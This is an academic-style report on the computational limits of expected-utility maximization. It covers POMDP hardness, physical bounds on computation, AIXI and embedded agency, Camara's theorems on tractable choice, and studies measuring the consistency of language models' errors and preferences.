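Approximation can still succeed where a restriction alone would not. Drawing 10,000 random samples from a network is usually enough to estimate the probability of an event to within 0.01, however complicated the network is. Sampling fails if the person needs a probability given some very unlikely evidence, because almost none of the samples will match that evidence. In the earlier example with thirty coin flips and a hidden formula, the evidence could have a probability of about one in a billion. A theory that relied on sampling would therefore have to add that people rarely reason from evidence that improbable, which is a restriction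 on the inputs that researchers could test.

### Evolution, learning and "as if" explanations

Lieder and Griffiths answer the regress by arguing that evolution, cognitive development and lifelong learning have already found good methods for most of the decisions people face, so people don't solve the optimization themselves. For a familiar kind of problem, a person only has to apply a simple rule, much as a trained network runs without repeating its training.

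This explains how someone can use a good shortcut without first calculating that it is good. It also fits the requirement that one method serve many problems, because selection and learning favor methods that do well on average. It does not show that these methods are the best possible. Natural selection and learning are physical processes with a limited number of trials, and hardness results apply to them as to any other procedure. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) rules for choosing between two actions based on ten yes-or-no cues. Selection can find a good rule without trying them all, but it is not guaranteed to find the best one.

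Lieder and Griffiths accept much of this. They replace the true environment in their formula with what a person has been able to learn about it, directly or through evolution. They still expect people to fall short of this revised standard, because the mechanisms of adaptation are also limited, and suggest that people may need heuristics for choosing heuristics. They therefore give up the claim that human shortcuts are exactly optimal, though their reply still supports a claim that the shortcuts are well adapted.

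It also doesn't fully explain the results of the web task, where people adopted suitable strategies for artificial environments within one session of 25 scored rounds. Evolution cannot have prepared them for those environments. The simplest model, in which people consider only the immediate benefit of the next click, predicted their behavior poorly. It is still unclear how they learn good strategies so quickly.

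A second reply is that the optimization describes behavior. A falling stone follows Newton's equations without solving them, and a person might likewise behave *as if* maximizing a formula without computing it. Ho and colleagues take a similar position when they warn that their search through all subsets of obstacles does not model what happens in people's minds.

The "as if" explanation is a good answer to the complaint that nobody consciously compares 128 mazes, but it does not remove the computational limit, because the brain still has to turn each problem into a choice. If the choices were optimal for every problem of an intractable kind, the process that produced them would be a fast algorithm for that kind of problem. An "as if" explanation can therefore be exactly true only for problems whose best choices are feasible to compute. In later work, van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues propose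 an interpretation of "as if" that fits this constraint and keeps the original aims of rational analysis.

Outside that range, the match can only be approximate, and it is not obvious what that means. *Approximating Bayes* (Levy, 2025) considers three interpretations of the claim that the mind approximates one computation by carrying out another, and finds problems with each. The question matters for the web task because best-first search and the optimal strategy lead to similar clicks in the first experiment, so a volunteer who had never weighed the cost of a click could still appear to approximate the optimum. When the large rewards were moved, the two strategies led to different clicks, and people changed their strategy in the direction the optimal model predicts. This is evidence against a single fixed rule, but people could still be using a few simple rules with a rough sense of when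 to use each.

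## Whether every physical agent must fall short

A brain cannot make the best choice in every problem of an intractable kind, and the reason has nothing to do with neurons. The same reasoning seems to apply to any physical agent:

1. An agent that maximizes expected utility exactly takes a best action in every sequential decision problem it meets.
2. No efficient method finds a best action in every finite-horizon POMDP, unless P = PSPACE, and no method at all does so in every infinite-horizon one.
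3. A physical agent has limited time and memory, and can compute only what some algorithm can compute.
4. Therefore, every physical agent falls short of exact maximization.

The third premise is an assumption about physics, though a widely accepted one. The argument is weakest where it moves from the first two premises to the conclusion. The first premise is about the problems an agent actually meets, but the theorems behind the second are about a whole class of problems, so an agent that never meets a hard problem in that class could satisfy all three premises and still maximize expected utility exactly.

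### Three meanings of falling short

The conclusion could mean any of three things:

- each agent fails on some problem;
- some problem defeats every agent;
- each agent fails in the world it is in.

The undecidability proof shows that every agent that follows an algorithm and could face any POMDP fails on some problem. For each such algorithm, the proof constructs a choice between a "left" and a "right" POMDP that the algorithm gets wrong. Over finite horizons, every agent that decides in polynomial time also fails on some problem, unless P = PSPACE.

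Every agent can fail on some problem even if no single problem defeats them all. For any particular left-or-right choice, either an agent that always goes left or one that always goes right will be correct. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves a similar result for programs that predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. For any such program, another program can run it and output the opposite of each prediction, producing a sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every step. Yet some other predictor gets that sequence entirely right, because it contains a copy of the program that generates it.

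In some infinite problems, no computable agent can act optimally. Nachbar and Zame prove in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996) that in many such games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best response.

A simple game shows how this can happen. It uses a numbered list of all computer programs. In round n, the agent says "left" or "right", and the opponent starts running program n on input n while continuing to run the programs it started earlier. If program n ever outputs one of the two words, the agent receives a bonus of 1 if it said the other word in round n. For any computable agent, some program k takes a round number and outputs what the agent says in that round. In round k, the opponent therefore starts a program that outputs the agent's own word, and the agent misses a bonus it could have earned by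 saying the other word.

The loss may be tiny. With a discount factor of 0.95 and k = 1,000, the missed bonus is worth less than 10⁻²² at the start of the game.

No theorem in this report implies that every agent fails in the world it is in. An agent that faced only tiger problems could maximize expected utility exactly by counting sounds. To conclude that an agent falls short in its own world, we also need the premise that this world contains problems it cannot solve, and only observation can support that premise. Observation often does support it, and this doesn't require complexity theory. The chess-playing transformer missed 4.6% of puzzles with known solutions, and many volunteers in the box task chose the losing button on their last move.

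### Large tables and physical limits

Hardness theorems describe how difficulty grows with the size of the input, but an agent meets finitely many problems, each of finite size. A large enough table could list the right action for each. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of AIXI* that an agent with a fixed lifetime has only finitely many policies to choose from, so the best one fits in a finite number of bits and is computable.

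*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses the same idea for a table that lists a reply to every possible conversation. Such a table would work, but its size would grow exponentially with the conversation's length.

Physics limits how large a table can be. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* starts from a theorem of quantum mechanics that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) elementary operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. One kilogram of matter, with all its mass available as energy, can therefore perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. If it occupies one liter, its entropy limits its memory to about 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. A computer at these limits would be hotter than 500 million degrees, so no practical device will come close to them.

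Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* extends the calculation to everything within the cosmic horizon. Since the Big Bang, the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits, or on 10¹²⁰ bits if gravity can also store information.

An exponential table exceeds these limits quickly. If it uses one bit for each possible sequence of yes-or-no observations, it exceeds the memory of the one-liter computer after 104 observations and the storage capacity of the matter in the universe after about 300. There are about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ possible black-and-white images of 20 × 20 pixels, so a table with one bit for each image would exceed even the larger estimate.

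This rules out the table but not every agent, because a short rule may give the same actions as an enormous table. To rule out every agent, a theorem has to cover every possible device at a definite input size. Stockmeyer and Meyer, in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*, prove a result of this kind for a formal language about whole numbers and finite sets of them. Any circuit that correctly decides the truth of all formulas of up to 610 symbols needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates. Even with gates as small as protons, such a circuit would not fit in the known universe. A computer can reuse gates, but each use counts as an operation, and 10¹²⁵ operations is about 100,000 times Lloyd's total for the history of the universe.

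An agent that had to bet on such formulas would therefore face a finite problem that no ordinary computer could solve without error. The theorem does not cover quantum computers. However, this problem could not arise in full in any physical world. A referee that always paid for correct answers would need at least as many gates, since anyone could learn whether a formula was true by betting on it and seeing whether the referee paid.

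In the planning problems built from formulas, by contrast, the world is simple and only the best policy is hard to find. The hardness theorems for those problems are asymptotic, so they give no comparable figure for inputs of a particular size and call for caution when applied to them.

### Agents with a last step

The problem can be undecidable only if the number of steps is unlimited. With any fixed limit, an algorithm could in principle compare all the policies. Lloyd's figures imply that no agent has had time for more than about 10¹²⁰ decisions.

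An agent may still face an infinite-horizon problem if it doesn't know which step will be its last. But a constant chance of ending at each step works like a discount factor, and with discounting an algorithm can always find an action within any chosen margin of the best. Undecidability therefore hardly limits how well a physical agent can do.

The finite-horizon results matter more, but for a single agent whose states are listed explicitly, they establish intractability only if P ≠ PSPACE. The proof that compact MDPs need exponential time does not require this assumption, but it uses exponentially long runs. Planning for a team whose members observe different things is the clearest case that avoids both limitations, because it provably takes more than polynomial time even when runs are short. However, that theorem describes how planning time grows with input size, so a particular team's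 task may still be easy.

### Small worlds

An agent that cannot maximize over the whole world might still maximize exactly over a simplified model of it. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage called such a model a small world. It keeps a few of the distinctions between states of the larger world and ignores the rest. Savage thought people could not plan even a picnic or a game of chess by considering every possible policy.

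If the omitted details don't affect which action is best, the best action in the small world is also best in the large one. For example, a person who forgets about a wall can still choose the best route if the wall doesn't block any sensible route.

Other omissions reduce the agent's reward. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem treats its listens as independent, but an echo makes the second sound always repeat the first. After two matching sounds, the agent is 97% sure which door hides the tiger and opens the other one, for an expected reward of about 6.7 according to its model. The true probability is still 85%, so the actual expected reward is −6.5.

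This agent maximizes expected utility according to its own probabilities. That standard is very easy to meet, since an agent whose model included only one available action would always meet it. Calling an agent optimal for its model is informative only if the model is reasonable for the agent to use. Choosing a model is itself a decision, and finding the best one can take more work than solving the original problem, as it did for the mazes with 128 possible simplifications.

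A small model can also be intractable. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and the POMDPs built from logical formulas have short descriptions too.

### AIXI and its approximations

Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, takes the opposite approach to a small world and considers every environment that a computer program could generate. A program q that is L bits long receives a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. At step k, AIXI chooses the action a(k) that attains the first maximum in

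max over a(k) Σ over e(k) … max over a(m) Σ over e(m) [ r(k) + … + r(m) ] · Σ over q of 2⁻ᴸ,

where e(k) is the observation and reward at step k, m is the last step, and the final sum covers the programs that would produce exactly this history. This is backward induction with a probability distribution over all computable environments.

Leike and Hutter prove that no algorithm computes AIXI's actions. Suppose some program did. A trap environment could run that program, pay 0 per step as long as the agent did what the program predicted, and pay 1 per step forever after the agent first did something else. The proof then derives a contradiction:

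- The trap is computable, so AIXI gives it some positive weight w from the start.
- AIXI always acts as the program predicts, so it receives only zeros. It learns to expect more of them, and the value it assigns to continuing eventually falls below w.
- The trap fits everything AIXI has seen, so its weight is still at least w. Deviating would earn the maximum reward in the trap, so it is worth at least w.
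- AIXI should therefore deviate, although the program correctly predicts that it won't.

Anyone can build the same trap for any other computable agent, which then earns nothing while an agent that acts differently earns 1 per step. An agent that earns nothing in the trap may still have maximized expected utility if it had good reason to consider the trap very unlikely.

Accepting a margin of error helps less than it does when the model is known. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI as originally defined is not even limit computable, meaning no program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one. One reason is that two actions may have exactly equal values, which is hard to confirm. Another is that the original infinite-horizon definition counts only futures that never end. If the agent instead counts all the rewards it receives and accepts a margin of error ε, it becomes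 limit computable, although no one can generally tell when the program has settled.

Even this version is not always computable. The weights depend on the programming language, and some languages give a large weight to an environment that offers a choice between a reward of 1/2 per step and a bet on whether a given program halts. The wrong choice loses at least 1/8 of the maximum value, so an agent that never lost more than 1/9 of it would solve the halting problem.

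If the agent knows which computable environment it is in, and that environment never ends, an algorithm can find a near-optimal policy for any computable discounting. The problem is harder when the agent is uncertain over all computable environments at once. A physical agent cannot be AIXI, but it could maximize expected utility over a narrower set of hypotheses. As with small worlds, the question is then whether that set is adequate.

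### Agents inside their environment

AIXI affects its environment only through its actions, much as a person affects a video game by pressing buttons. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) make this comparison in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* and note that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. Therefore, none of those environments can contain AIXI.

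Physical agents, however, are part of the world they have to predict. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue that this raises problems that more computing power alone would not solve. An agent smaller than its world cannot store an exact model of it. Lloyd's totals are also the minimum needed to simulate the universe exactly, so nothing inside the universe can do so.

If every hypothesis an agent can store is false, the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning no longer apply, and the agent's probabilities may swing back and forth forever. Even an agent that knew the exact laws of physics might be unable to work out what they imply. Standard probability theory doesn't cover this case because it assumes an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

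The agent may still choose well without an exact model, since the best action may be obvious. But even in a trivial choice, self-knowledge can leave a conditional probability undefined. If an agent is certain it will not take action a, then P(a) = 0, and the probability of an outcome given a is 0/0.

Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that can take $5 or $10. It can read its own program, which searches for a proof that taking $5 leads to more money than taking $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. A proof of the following statement, S, would be enough for it to take the $5: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." If the agent found a proof of S, it would take the $5, and S would be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that S is true if S is provable.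 By a theorem of Martin Löb, it follows that S is provable. With enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

More computation causes this mistake rather than preventing it. The example does not prove that every agent of this kind must fail, because another design might avoid the false proof. But it does show a gap in the first step of the argument, because "take the action with the highest expected utility" has no clear meaning until someone specifies what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Researchers have not agreed on how to specify this for an agent that can predict itself.

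One proposal is to use a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, and answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Agents with such an oracle can include one another among their hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider a version of AIXI with this oracle an excellent approach and note that a program can approximate the oracle with answers that keep improving, but the approach still assumes unlimited computation.

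A simpler idea is for the agent to predict both its own actions and its observations with one combined model. Even in an environment that only repeats each action back to the agent, some sequences of actions keep this model from learning the pattern. Whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence is an open question.

### Whether hardness limits capability

An agent that falls short of exact maximization may still be far more capable than people. Some writers have argued that complexity theory makes this unlikely for AI. Ramez Naam argues that most interesting problems become much harder as they grow, so a more intelligent machine would solve only slightly larger ones and gain little. Nathan Myhrvold similarly expected computationally hard problems to guarantee work for people in fields such as mathematics.

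In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen disputes almost every step of this argument. Hardness theorems usually concern exact answers to the worst cases, but approximate answers are often useful and typical cases are often easier. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard, yet researchers have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly and come within 0.05% of the optimum for one with 1.9 million. Two agents that face the same growth in difficulty can also differ enormously in speed, hardware and methods.

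Small advantages can also have large effects. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated 3358, while the world champion Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2882. Those ratings imply that Komodo would score 94% in single games and, if draws are ignored, win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Branwen concludes that complexity classes show at most that neither people nor machines are omnipotent.

Later developments have weakened Myhrvold's example. In November 2026 Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that AI models were finding proofs themselves, which he had not imagined less than five years earlier. He added that, apart from breaking codes, he was running out of real-world problems that still seemed to require P = NP.

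The best reply to Branwen is more modest than Naam's argument. A reader commenting on *Complexity no bar to AI*, the essay's LessWrong page, defends complexity as a decent guide to a task's difficulty, especially when it measures how hard it is on average to find an approximate answer. Where exponential growth is unavoidable, extra computing power helps little. If each further step of look-ahead multiplies the work by six, as in a POMDP with three actions and two observations, a million times as much computation adds fewer than eight steps. Going from 10¹⁸ operations per second to Lloyd's limit for a kilogram of matter adds about 42 steps.

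This reply gives a good reason to expect slow progress on particular tasks, but it does not establish a general limit on capability. It applies only if typical cases of a task are hard even to approximate, which the worst-case theorems do not show, and if the agent has no way around the task. Cryptographers design codes so that typical cases are hard, but Branwen notes that intelligence agencies have often avoided the mathematics by stealing keys, tampering with hardware or exploiting faulty software.

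## In which ways limited agents depart from expected-utility maximization

An agent can fall short of expected-utility maximization by getting less utility than was possible, or by making choices that no utility function could explain. It can do the first without doing the second. For example, an agent in the three-step tiger problem that cares only about never opening the tiger's door will listen all three times. It collects a reward of −3, while the best plan has an expected reward of 2.72. Its choices still maximize expected utility, but for a simpler goal than the one the rewards describe.

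Almost any behavior maximizes expected utility for some utility function if utility may depend on every detail of what happens. For example, an agent that walks in circles maximizes a utility function that rewards walking in circles. To show that no utility function fits a set of choices, one must first specify what utility may depend on, such as the amount of money the agent has at the end.

### A planner that changes its mind

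Suppose an agent has a complete map of two paths but works out consequences only two steps ahead. The left path gives a reward of 5 at the second step and nothing later. The right path gives 4 at the second step and 6 at the third. After the first step, the agent can switch paths for a penalty of 1.

At the start, the agent counts 5 on the left and 4 on the right, so it goes left. One step later, its calculation reaches the third step, and it now counts 10 on the right. Crossing is worth 9 after the toll and staying is worth 5, so it crosses. It ends with 9, although going right at the start would have given it 10.

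This agent would take 10 if offered a direct choice between 9 and 10. No utility function of final money explains both that choice and the detour. The map matters because an agent with no information about the third step could have made the same moves and still maximized expected utility given its beliefs.

Fixing the horizon at the first two steps removes the inconsistency but makes the result worse. An agent that counts only money from those steps also goes left, but then stays, because it counts 5 for staying and 4 − 1 = 3 for crossing. Its choices fit a utility function exactly, but it ends with 5, while the planner that changed its plan ended with 9.

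### Camara's theorem on tractable choice

Camara (2021) proved in *Computationally Tractable Choice* that limited agents face a similar trade-off in general. The agent in the model makes n decisions at once. For each decision, it picks one gamble from a list, and it can combine these picks in any way. Several gambles may depend on the same chance event. The outcome is a list of n numbers, such as the income from each of n assets. With 30 decisions and two gambles for each, there are 60 gambles but about a billion combinations.

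The theorem concerns three properties of the agent's choices:

- They are *rational* if some continuous utility function u exists such that the agent always picks an option with the highest expected u. This u need not be what the agent really cares about.
- They are *tractable* if some algorithm makes them, from every menu, in time polynomial in the length of the menu's description.
- They are *symmetric* if relabeling the decisions changes nothing, as when a dollar from one asset is as good as a dollar from another.

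Camara proves that if choices have all three properties, then, unless P = NP, the utility function behind them is a sum with a separate term for each decision:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

An agent with such a utility function can make each decision without considering the others, which is called narrow choice bracketing. In the example with 30 decisions, it evaluates 60 gambles instead of a billion combinations. Conversely, if the utility function is a sum and easy to compute, choosing from these menus is tractable.

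An investor who cares only about total income can have a utility function that is a sum of this kind only if it is linear in income, which makes the investor indifferent between a sure $50 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. Unless P = NP, a risk-averse investor who cares about the total cannot maximize expected utility exactly from every menu in polynomial time.

A risk-averse person can sometimes decide on each gamble separately and do as well as by deciding on them jointly. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) characterizes the preferences for which separate and joint decisions always agree. For some kinds of choice, these include constant absolute risk aversion, where utility is −exp(−θ · total). If the gambles are independent, expected utility is a product with one factor per gamble, so the person can optimize each factor separately. Camara's menus also contain gambles that depend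 on the same event, and expected utility does not factor this way for those gambles.

### A small example and the proof

Camara uses an example with fruit to show how bracketing can lower expected utility. Before a fair coin is flipped, a person chooses whether to receive an apple on heads or on tails, and makes the same choice for a pear. The person can eat only one fruit before the other spoils, so utility is 1 with any fruit and 0 with none. Choosing the apple on heads and the pear on tails guarantees a utility of 1, while choosing both on heads gives an expected utility of 1/2. A person who considers each fruit separately finds heads and tails equally good, and may well choose heads for both.

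The fruit problem encodes the formula (x or y) and (not x or not y). Let x mean "apple on heads" and y mean "pear on heads". The person gets fruit on heads if the first clause holds, and on tails if the second holds. Expected utility is the fraction of clauses that hold.

Any formula with two entries per clause can be translated in the same way. Each variable becomes a fruit, each clause becomes one of m equally likely events, and a choice delivers its fruit in the events whose clauses it makes true. The best combination of choices satisfies as many clauses as possible, and finding one is NP-hard.

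Camara's proof gives a translation for every symmetric utility function that is not a sum, though some of these translations take more work. If utility is the square of the total, for example, a clause with two true entries would earn 4 and a clause with one would earn 1, although both clauses are true. Camara splits each event into three parts and adjusts the payoffs so that every true clause counts the same.

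### Decisions that depend on one another

Real decisions are rarely symmetric. A person choosing where to live may also have to decide about snow boots, gasoline and 28 other products, each of which is more useful in some cities than in others. Once the city is fixed, the products don't affect one another, so the person can plan each purchase separately for each city and then compare the cities. With two cities and two options per product, this takes 120 evaluations, while checking every combination would take about two billion. Camara calls such methods dynamic choice bracketing, and they work much like backward induction.

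Camara measures the interdependence of decisions with a graph that has a point for each decision and a line between any two whose effects on utility do not separate. The graph's Hadwiger number is the size of the largest cluster, in which every point is connected to every other, that can be made by deleting points and merging connected ones. In the city example it is 2, however many products there are. If this number grows no faster than log n and utility is easy to compute, choosing from these menus is tractable, provided the agent may use a hint of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the menu's description.

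Camara also proved the converse, that rational and tractable choices require such slow growth, but the proof assumed a form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that allows hints. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes that form too, because its algorithm is deterministic and needs no hint. Camara's proof therefore no longer establishes the converse.

A weaker statement from the same paper still holds. If no polynomial-size circuits solve satisfiability, as the earlier result on large policies in fully visible worlds also assumes, the Hadwiger number of a rational and tractable agent cannot grow as fast as any fixed power of n, such as √n. For a million decisions, log₂ n is about 20 and √n is 1,000. Whether the number can grow at a rate between log n and a fixed power of n, such as (log n)², is now an open question. The theorem for symmetric choices is unaffected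 because it assumes only P ≠ NP.

### Doing better by violating the axioms

An agent whose true goal is not a sum could still choose consistently by maximizing a different utility function that is a sum. Camara gives an example in which this can turn out badly. Suppose an agent wants to maximize the expected square root of its total payoff. It faces 100 decisions, and one of 102 equally likely events will occur. For each decision, it chooses between a *solo* gamble, which pays 1 in an event unique to that decision, and a *common* gamble, which pays 1 in either of the last two events.

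A common gamble pays twice as often as a solo one, so an agent that makes each decision separately and prefers 1 to 0 takes the common gamble every time. With probability 2/102 it receives 100, which has a utility of 10 (the square root of 100), so its expected utility is about 0.20. Taking every solo gamble would give it 1 with probability 100/102, for an expected utility of about 0.98. With 10,000 decisions, deciding separately yields only about 2% of the expected utility of taking every solo gamble.

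A greedy algorithm avoids the trap. It goes through the decisions in order and picks whatever adds most to the expected utility of the choices already made, as if all later decisions would yield nothing. Here it first takes one common gamble. A second would add only 0.83/102, while a solo gamble adds 1/102, so it then takes 99 solo gambles and reaches 0.99, the best possible value. Camara proves that the algorithm always achieves at least half of the optimum if utility never falls as payoffs rise and has diminishing returns.

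Using the greedy algorithm can make an agent's choices inconsistent. Change the fruit problem so that the coin lands heads 51% of the time and the pear can come only on heads or not at all. The best combination is the apple on tails and the pear on heads, worth 1. The greedy algorithm places the apple first, on heads for 0.51, and the pear then adds nothing. But if the agent has only these two combinations to choose from, it can easily compute both values and take the better one. It therefore picks the better combination from the short menu and the worse one from the long menu, and no single utility function explains both choices.

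Camara's general result is a trilemma for many goals, including the square root of the total. An agent can have any two of the following but not all three: tractable choices, choices that obey the expected-utility axioms, and a guarantee of some fixed positive fraction of the optimum, however many decisions there are. The theorem assumes only that satisfiability has no polynomial-size circuits. The published proof uses the logarithmic bound at one step, but the weaker bound is enough there because it still leaves the agent treating nearly n of the decisions separately in some large menus, so the guaranteed fraction falls to zero.

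An agent that already has a consistent, tractable rule can also run the greedy algorithm and keep the better result. The combination never does worse than the consistent rule and always gets at least half of the optimum. These are worst-case comparisons, so a consistent rule alone may still do well on the menus an agent usually meets. If the agent's true goal is a sum that is easy to compute, a single rule can be consistent, tractable and guaranteed to get at least half of the optimum.

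### Coarse beliefs, missed implications and wording

The two-step planner departs from expected-utility maximization because its planning horizon moves forward with each step. People depart from it in a similar way when they stop planning at a large loss.

An agent can save memory by storing its beliefs coarsely. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem rounds its belief to the nearest quarter after every sound. After one sound from the left, the probability that the tiger is behind the left door is 0.85, which the agent rounds to 0.75. A second sound from the left raises this to 0.94, which it rounds to 1. After that, no further sound can change the belief under Bayes' rule. After two more sounds, both from the right, the correct probability is one half, but the agent is still certain and opens the right door, for an expected reward of −45. If the two sounds from the right had come first, it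 would have opened the left door on the same evidence.

An agent may also fail to see what its own beliefs imply. Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic might pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if 8,051 is prime. The ticket is worthless, because 8,051 is 83 × 97. Standard expected-utility theory rules out this mistake by assuming that agents know everything their beliefs imply. With larger numbers, finding the factors can take far more computation than the bet is worth, and paying 50 cents may be sensible.

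Finally, choices may depend on the description of the options. In Camara's example, a holding company offers an investor a share in its profits. The investor can value the share easily if the company lists what each subsidiary will pay, but may turn down the same payments if the company instead states that profits will be high when a certain route-planning puzzle has a short enough solution. Even the order of a list can matter. In the problem with the biased coin, the greedy algorithm gets 0.51 if the apple comes first but 1 if the pear does, because it then puts the pear on heads and the apple on tails.

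### How AI systems' errors vary between runs

Researchers have tested AI systems for both stable errors and stable preferences. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same tasks many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance's share of the total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

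For programming tasks, error-incoherence, the share of a model's error due to variance, was calculated from which automatic tests the model's code passed. If the model passes a test in a fraction p of its runs, its average error on that test is 1 − p. Squared bias accounts for (1 − p)² of this and variance for p(1 − p), so the share due to variance is p. With equally weighted tests, error-incoherence is therefore the chance that a model that has failed a test would pass it in a new run.

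The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all reasoning models from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Most experiments used at least 30 runs per question. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions that led to longer reasoning or more actions. Such questions also tend to be harder, so to control for difficulty, the researchers split each question's runs at the median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more incoherent.

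Model size had a less uniform effect. In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that minimizes a function step by step. Making these networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance.

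Averaging several answers reduced variance but not bias. When o4-mini answered each science question 320 times, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32. If variance made up half of the error in single answers, it would make up only about 3% of the remaining error after averaging 32. An agent that acts in the world can rarely average its attempts, because it cannot undo one attempt to make another.

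*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that, by the study's measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent although it almost never errs, and a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. In the comments on that post, the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word for the consistency of errors across runs, and that some of their writing had overstated the results' implications for alignment. In their revised summary, they still call the effect of length their most robust finding.

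*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for that effect. A long argument can make more of the answers to a question look plausible than a short one can, so answers from longer runs might vary more because of the questions rather than the models. Splitting runs at the median doesn't rule this out.

Error-incoherence also fails to detect the kind of inconsistency in Camara's theorem. The greedy algorithm gives the same answer every time, so all its error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0, even though no utility function explains its choices.

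### How consistent AI systems' preferences are

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked directly for a utility function in language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models to choose between two at a time by answering "A" or "B". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and combined the answers into a probability, for each pair, that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

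They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has a utility drawn from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). It predicts that a language model will choose x over y with probability

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, this is 84%. The fit improved as models grew larger. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, became rarer and fell below 1% in the largest models. Random answers would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

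Larger models also came closer to the expected-utility rule. The value they gave a lottery was closer to the probability-weighted average value of its prizes, even when they had to estimate the odds themselves. In 20 small two-step processes, the value they gave the first state more closely matched the values of the states it was likely to lead to.

When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their own highest-utility option only a little over 60% of the time. As models grew, their choices between money now and money later also fitted hyperbolic discounting better and exponential discounting worse. Suppose an agent divides a reward by 1 + t when it is t months away. It prefers $100 now to $150 next month, which it values at only $75. A year in advance, it values the same two payments at $7.69 and $10.71, so it prefers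 the $150. If it always measures delay from the present, it will switch to the $100 as the date approaches, like the two-step planner. The researchers compared only immediate with delayed payments, so they did not observe such a reversal.

### Why both findings can be true

The preference questions in one study take one letter to answer, while the software repairs in the other can take many dependent actions. If an agent follows its own ranking in 99% of decisions and its slips are independent, it will look almost perfectly consistent on single questions, but only 37% of its 100-decision runs will be free of slips.

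Combining answers also hides some of the variation. If a model always answers "A", swapping the options gives each outcome half of the choices, so the model appears indifferent instead of contradictory. Pooling repeated answers reduces variance much as averaging did in the experiments by Hägele and colleagues.

Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise with model size even as variance falls. The two studies' trends with model size therefore conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.04 and 0.06. The larger model makes a quarter as much error and varies less from run to run, but variance accounts for 60% of its error, compared with 25% for the small model. On easy questions, even this share fell with size, so the two studies' results agree.

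Neither study tested whether utilities inferred from a model's short answers predict what it does over a long task. A model could rank 500 outcomes almost consistently and still take an inefficient route to the one it ranks highest, as the two-step planner does.
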